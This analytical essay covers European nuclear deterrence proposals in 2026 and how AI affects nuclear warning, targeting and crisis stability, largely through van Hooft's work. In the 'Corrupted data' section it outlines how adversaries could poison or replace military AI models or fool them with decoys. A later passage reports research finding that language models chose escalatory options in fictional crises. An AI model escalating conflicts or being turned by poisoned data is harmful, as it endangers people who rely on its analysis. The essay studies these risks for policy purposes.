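In its project on inadvertent escalation, RAND applies lessons from Cold War Europe and the Western Pacific, drawing on European and Russian sources. The project's seminar series is called "Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age". The researchers also run scenario exercises and wargames in which policymakers make the decisions. Wargames suit the problem because there has never been a large conventional war between nuclear powers to study, but players who know they are in a game may take more risks than a real government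 would.

### Rival proposals in 2026

*The Europeanization of Deterrence* (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 Macron announced an increase in French nuclear capabilities and described a European deterrent built around them. This policy of "forward deterrence" conflicts with van Hooft's 2024 warning about larger arsenals. But it addresses a weakness in his plan, since a government facing a nuclear threat may not feel safe with conventional missiles alone.

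The European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Under my parapluie* examines whether France has the capacity and the commitment to replace the American guarantee. Van Hooft's reasoning about distance implies that a French promise should be easier to believe than an American one, because France can't withdraw from Europe. But France would still be risking Paris for Tallinn, and a later president might decide not to take that risk.

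Capacity is also in doubt. Kyiv Post's *Moscow’s Expanding Air Defenses May Undermine Europe’s Nuclear Arsenal* cites a warning from Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. He says a limited British or French nuclear strike might fail if Russia could match the roughly 90 per cent interception rate that Israel and the United States reportedly achieved against Iranian missiles in 2024. British and French missiles are harder to intercept than Iran's, so the comparison may exaggerate the problem. Better Russian defences would also weaken van Hooft's case for cruise missiles, which relies on those defences' poor performance in Ukraine.

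Desmaele and Cooper (2026) question whether Europe needs limited nuclear options. In *International Affairs*, they trace the belief that it does to Cold War thinking, which has led to calls for British and French tactical weapons. Van Hooft takes a middle position. He thinks the lack of limited nuclear options matters but would compensate for it mostly with conventional forces.

Europe could go further and openly plan to use conventional missiles for counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces. Van Hooft and Ellison recommend missiles that could do this, but they want them mainly as leverage. An actual counterforce plan might limit the damage to Europe without Europe using nuclear weapons. But if Russia had 1,500 tactical warheads and Europe somehow destroyed 90 per cent of them, Russia would still have 150 and a strong reason to use them.

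Other proposals would give Europe a nuclear policy separate from Washington's. ENSG's *Mind the Deterrence Gap* (2026) compares five options, including a larger British and French role, a common European deterrent and conventional deterrence alone. Van Hooft's current position, which combines conventional weapons with British and French support, doesn't match any one of them. The council he has proposed could give Europeans a common policy while Paris and London kept control of their own nuclear weapons. It would make cooperation more routine, but it could not bind a future French president or British prime minister to use those weapons.

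The British strategist Lawrence Freedman argued in 2025 that nuclear strategy should begin with the problem at hand, Ukraine. If Ukraine loses, the West will face enormous problems, and if Russia keeps failing there, it will be easier to deter later. Van Hooft warned the Dutch parliament that Europe might break its promises to supply Ukraine with ammunition. European governments will have to pay for that ammunition now while also paying for missiles that may not be ready for years.

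## AI and the decision to use nuclear weapons

Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence to work out what an adversary is doing, which adds to the danger that a government will misread an attack. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a February 2024 article for the Dutch journal *Atlantisch Perspectief*, van Hooft argued that leaders are unlikely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. He worries more about AI in the warnings and intelligence that those leaders would base their decision on.

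### Who gives the order

In nuclear policy, "human in the loop" means that a person, not a machine, must make the decision to launch. Van Hooft considers this rule uncontroversial. In most nuclear-armed states, one leader, whom he calls a "nuclear monarch", can order a launch alone. These leaders have seldom wanted to share this authority even with their own officers, so he sees little reason for them to hand it to a computer.

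Official statements mostly support him. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly made such a commitment, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

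The Soviet Union came close to an exception with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. Valery Yarynych, one of its designers, said that an official had to switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions and the line to the General Staff went dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. By his account, a person still made the final decision. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto 2025), an HCSS report to which van Hooft contributed, calls a "dead hand" of this kind by far the most destabilising use of AI in nuclear strategy.

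A leader's wish for control could also be a reason to automate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) points out that an autocrat who fears disobedient officers may see algorithms as a way to rely on fewer of them. He also expects more interest in automation from states that doubt their arsenal would survive a first strike, such as North Korea or even Pakistan. Van Hooft's first premise is therefore more likely to hold for the United States than for a small and insecure dictatorship.

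In his article, van Hooft writes about how armed forces use AI and how this affects human judgement. He mentions machines that decide to destroy humanity only as a subject of films and television series, and he does not discuss whether an AI system might pursue aims of its own.

### Before the order

Van Hooft uses James Johnson's 2023 book *AI and the Bomb* to identify four points at which AI could enter nuclear strategy. In early warning and intelligence, AI could search images, radar and sonar data for silos, aircraft, mobile launchers and perhaps submarines. In command and control, van Hooft expects little direct use of AI at first, though it could help protect the networks from cyberattack. In missile delivery systems, it could improve accuracy and resistance to jamming. In conventional counterforce operations, it could help aircraft get through air defences, or help the defences stop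 them.

A leader can make the final decision and still depend on AI for almost all the information behind it. For example, a president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning. One program has classified a satellite signal as a missile launch, a second has estimated the targets and a third has ranked the possible responses. If the president then personally gives the order, this satisfies the rule that a human must decide, even though the president had no time to find out how any of the programs reached its result.

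A year later, Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI reached much the same conclusion. They think AI adds to the risk more by weakening the conditions in which people can use their judgement than by removing people. They say this also applies to AI in conventional forces, because those forces share so many sensors and command systems with nuclear forces. The way software presents information can push a commander towards escalation, even if it only describes the situation and recommends nothing.

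### Finding and hitting the launchers

In his American Academy chapter, van Hooft describes four pressures that new technologies put on strategic stability: transparency, precision, speed and disruption. AI contributes to transparency by combining data from many sensors, to speed through autonomous weapons and missile defences, and to disruption by making cyberweapons more effective. He discusses precision there mainly in connection with missiles, and in the 2024 article he adds AI as a way to make them more accurate.

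States developed most of these technologies for conventional war, but together they make it easier to find and destroy another country's nuclear weapons. This threatens first-strike stability even if the technology works badly, because a government that merely believes its launchers are visible may build more of them or plan to launch on warning (before the enemy's missiles land).

Horowitz doubts that AI will make such an attack practical. An attacker who locates a mobile launcher must still hit it, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would be 10 kilometres away after a missile flight of 15 minutes. The attacker would also have to follow all the launchers at once across a large country. At sea, underwater drones have limited power and poor communications, and tracking submarines would take a very large number of sensors.

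He acknowledges that his reassurance depends on AI and other technologies, such as batteries, not advancing much faster than experts expect. In a 2017 survey he cites, AI researchers thought on average that it would take about 45 years for a machine to be able to do mathematical research, but AI systems were doing it within ten years.

The size of the arsenal matters too. SIPRI expects the large and varied arsenals of advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, while smaller ones may become more vulnerable. For example, if AI gave an attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying any one launcher, independently of the others, the attacker would have about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of a rival's launchers if the rival had 10, but less than a 1 per cent chance if it had 100. Van Hooft's warning about a disarming strike is therefore more urgent for North Korea or Pakistan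 than for Russia. China lies somewhere in between, and SIPRI thinks worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one cause of its nuclear build-up.

Ellison and colleagues call the discussion of new technologies and nuclear weapons "both alarmist and unspecific", though they think the risks are real. They asked 25 experts to rate the effect of five technologies on strategic stability from 1 to 5. For a first strike, 24 per cent gave AI a 4 or 5, compared with 68 per cent for hypersonic missiles and 62 per cent for space systems. For targeting and analysis, which they count as a way to disrupt an adversary's command, 66 per cent gave AI a 4 or 5.

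These results fit van Hooft's view that the greater danger lies in information and analysis. They are only a rough guide, since one changed answer would move a percentage by at least four points. Some of the percentages for AI cannot come from 25 answers and seem to be based on about 21, so a few experts probably skipped those questions.

Ellison and colleagues also recount private meetings in which senior American officials could not name any Chinese military AI programme that worried them. This supports the complaint about vague alarm, but it also supports van Hooft's point about perception, because Beijing would find it hard to calm a fear that isn't about a particular weapon.

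### What AI would have changed in 1962 and 1983

Van Hooft argues that AI could undermine crisis stability because AI systems are opaque to their users, a crisis leaves little time to examine them, and people tend to think of machines as objective. A system might interpret an exercise as preparation for an attack, and nobody would question it in time. He compares this with two Cold War incidents in which one officer's judgement was decisive.

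In 1983 Soviet early-warning satellites appeared to show an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the data did not look like a real attack and reported a malfunction. The satellite system was automated but did not use machine learning. A modern one might have recognised the error itself, or detected the supposed launch sooner and given Petrov more time, which Horowitz counts among the possible benefits of AI.

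An AI system might also have made a more convincing error. No large nuclear attack has ever happened, so developers would have to train such a system on simulated ones. If it had reported an attack with 99 per cent confidence, Petrov could not have known whether that figure meant anything outside the simulations. His superiors might also have trusted the system enough to do without an officer in his position.

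Experiments give some support to this worry. Horowitz describes work by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave people a monitoring task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with none. The people with the aid showed what researchers call automation bias, missing events it had not pointed out and following its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

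The 1962 case is harder to connect with AI. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, men on a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo believed that an American ship was deliberately attacking them at the start of a nuclear war. One officer insisted on surfacing first. AI might have told the crew more about the ship's position and movements, but they needed to know what the Americans intended. According to the SIPRI paper, AI is much better at answering questions about position and movement than questions about intent. An AI assessment could still have settled the argument on board by giving one side the authority of a machine.

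Van Hooft notes that human judgement was right in both incidents and in the other known cases. This is weaker evidence of human reliability than it seems, because a case in which the officer was wrong might have ended in nuclear war. The men who believed they were under attack in 1962 were also using human judgement. The two incidents are a good reason to keep someone who can question the warning, but they can't show that people are generally more reliable than software.

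The time that person has depends on the country. Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes. According to SIPRI, China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers, which would leave more time to correct a mistaken warning. Van Hooft discusses nuclear-armed states mostly as a group, but his two arguments apply to different states. The danger to first-strike stability is greatest for states with small arsenals, while that of a hasty response to a false warning is greatest for Russia and the United States, which have the largest arsenals.

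Trust in AI may also change over time. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as its reliability warrants. Van Hooft's warning applies to the first period. In the second, an officer might ignore a reliable system that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

In one of the fictional scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) describes a Taiwanese patrol boat colliding with an unmanned Chinese vessel in 2030. AI systems on both sides interpret each response as a provocation, people cannot keep up with the systems' recommendations, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. The scenario shows how small errors could compound, but not how likely this is. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues offered more direct evidence in 2024, when they found that language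 models often chose escalatory options in fictional crises. Their result may not apply to newer models or to AI that advises a real government.

### Corrupted data

AI analysis also gives an adversary a new target for deception. Van Hooft compares this with the contest between radar and radar jamming, and distinguishes false negatives, in which the analysis misses real weapons, from false positives, in which it detects weapons that don't exist.

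In a hypothetical case, country B has 100 mobile launchers, and country A uses AI to count them. B tampers with the data so that A counts only 60. In a crisis, if A has enough weapons to destroy 60 launchers, its leaders may believe they can disarm B by striking first, although 40 launchers would survive to retaliate. B may also take more risks because it knows that A cannot see its whole force. If A discovers the deception, it may suspect that B hid the launchers because it planned to attack.

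If B makes A count 140 launchers instead, A has more reason to hold back for now. But A will want extra weapons to deal with the 40 launchers that do not exist, and those weapons will put B's real launchers in more danger. B will then be tempted to build more or to exaggerate further. Van Hooft expects this kind of deception mainly from weaker states that doubt their ability to retaliate.

Both deceptions can therefore backfire. Hidden launchers are more likely to survive, but they do not deter an enemy who does not know about them. Invented launchers deter only until the enemy builds enough weapons to destroy them or learns that they are not real.

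Ellison and colleagues describe three ways an adversary could corrupt an AI system: slipping mislabelled examples into its training data, interfering with devices that contribute to the model, or breaking in and replacing the model. Deceiving a finished system from outside may be easier. They report NATO research in which systems classified tanks as cars and failed to identify tents, and in which basic camouflage fooled even advanced infrared sensors. Armies have always used decoys, but human analysts make different mistakes from one another. If a single model examines every image of a country, a decoy that fools it in one place may fool it everywhere.

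Van Hooft also suggests that terrorists or a millenarian rogue state might use faked data, rather than a bomb of their own, to make the great powers destroy each other. He gives no example, and the plotters would probably have to fool several separate sensors during a crisis without anyone noticing, so the danger from rival states is easier to believe.

### The 2022 ratings and proposals

Two years before the article, van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs (2022), in *Shifting sands of strategic stability*, compared AI with nine other military technologies, including hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons and missile defence. They rated each technology low, medium or high at four stages, using published research, interviews with experts and discussions within the team. An independent specialist reviewed the results. They considered only uses that could affect strategic stability, so they excluded software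 for military logistics, for example.

| Stage | Question | Rating for AI in 2022 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | How feasible is it to build? | Low | Chips, good data and engineers are scarce, and realistic testing is difficult |
| Proliferation | How likely is it to spread? | Medium | Algorithms spread quickly, but computing power and large datasets do not |
| Deployment | How easily can armed forces field it? | Medium | It needs advanced sensors and skills, but some existing platforms will do |
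| Employment | How easily can they use it? | Low | It requires changes in organisation and doctrine and raises legal and ethical objections |

The low rating for employment has held up least well. Israel has used AI systems to choose targets in Gaza, and press reports cited by Ellison and colleagues describe officers who did not have to check why a system had chosen a target. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar, so conventional weapons with AI have already struck parts of a nuclear force. Legal and ethical objections have evidently restrained armed forces less than van Hooft and his colleagues expected. Their caution may still be right for nuclear command itself, where Horowitz finds too little evidence in 2026 to judge what AI has changed.

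Van Hooft and colleagues' proposals have held up better than the ratings. They recommended cross-checking, so that no government would act on one system's output alone. If two warning systems each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on a given night, and their errors were unrelated, both would do so only once in a million nights. But two AI systems trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistake, which would make cross-checking much less protective. A second system should therefore use different sensors and training data. In 2025, SIPRI also recommended cross-checking, along with training operators to challenge what a system tells them.

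The 2022 report also proposed separating early warning from command and control, so that a false alarm could not directly trigger launch procedures. Both measures take time that a government fearing a first strike will be reluctant to give up. The report also proposed lowering the alert level of AI-enabled weapons, to avoid a military version of the sudden "flash crashes" that automated trading causes on stock markets.

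Van Hooft and his co-authors recommended that militaries give AI systems goals that the systems could not change, and use a separate program that could block unlawful actions. They presented this as a way to keep weapons within legal and military rules. The recommendation is close to work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, though fixed goals would not help if the designers had chosen them badly.

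Van Hooft's recommendations in 2024 were less specific. He thought it unrealistic to expect armed forces to give up the advantages of AI, and asked nuclear-armed states to understand better where they were using it and to develop common practices. States can easily promise to keep a human in the loop because doing so reveals almost nothing, but they would find it harder to agree on how much AI belongs in early warning. An outsider can't see how autonomous a system is, and a state that explained its safeguards might expose a weakness or help a rival build a better system.

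### AI as a subject for talks with China

In his February 2024 paper for the Dutch parliament, van Hooft nevertheless suggested that AI could give Europeans a subject to discuss with China, South Korea and Japan. He mentioned REAIM, a series of conferences on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023. HCSS, then his employer, acts as secretariat for a commission that the Dutch government launched at the first conference.

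The idea fits his view that Europe could help prepare talks between Washington and Beijing, because China sees Europe as less of a threat. Van Hooft also named obstacles, including European warships in the Indo-Pacific and restrictions on technology exports to China.

At the REAIM conference in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a plan for military AI, but China did not. Two months later, China agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was thus willing to discuss the subject, but the two countries reached their agreement without European mediation. Van Hooft had considered the decision to use nuclear weapons the least likely to pass to a machine.

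A more useful agreement would cover the systems that inform that decision. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would encourage governments to share information about such weapons and report accidents to each other. Ellison and colleagues advise Europeans to limit their own use of AI in decisions about force, as a signal to Beijing, and to keep talking to China even if Washington objects. Europe could set those limits alone, but Britain and France are the only European members of NATO that make decisions about using their own nuclear weapons.
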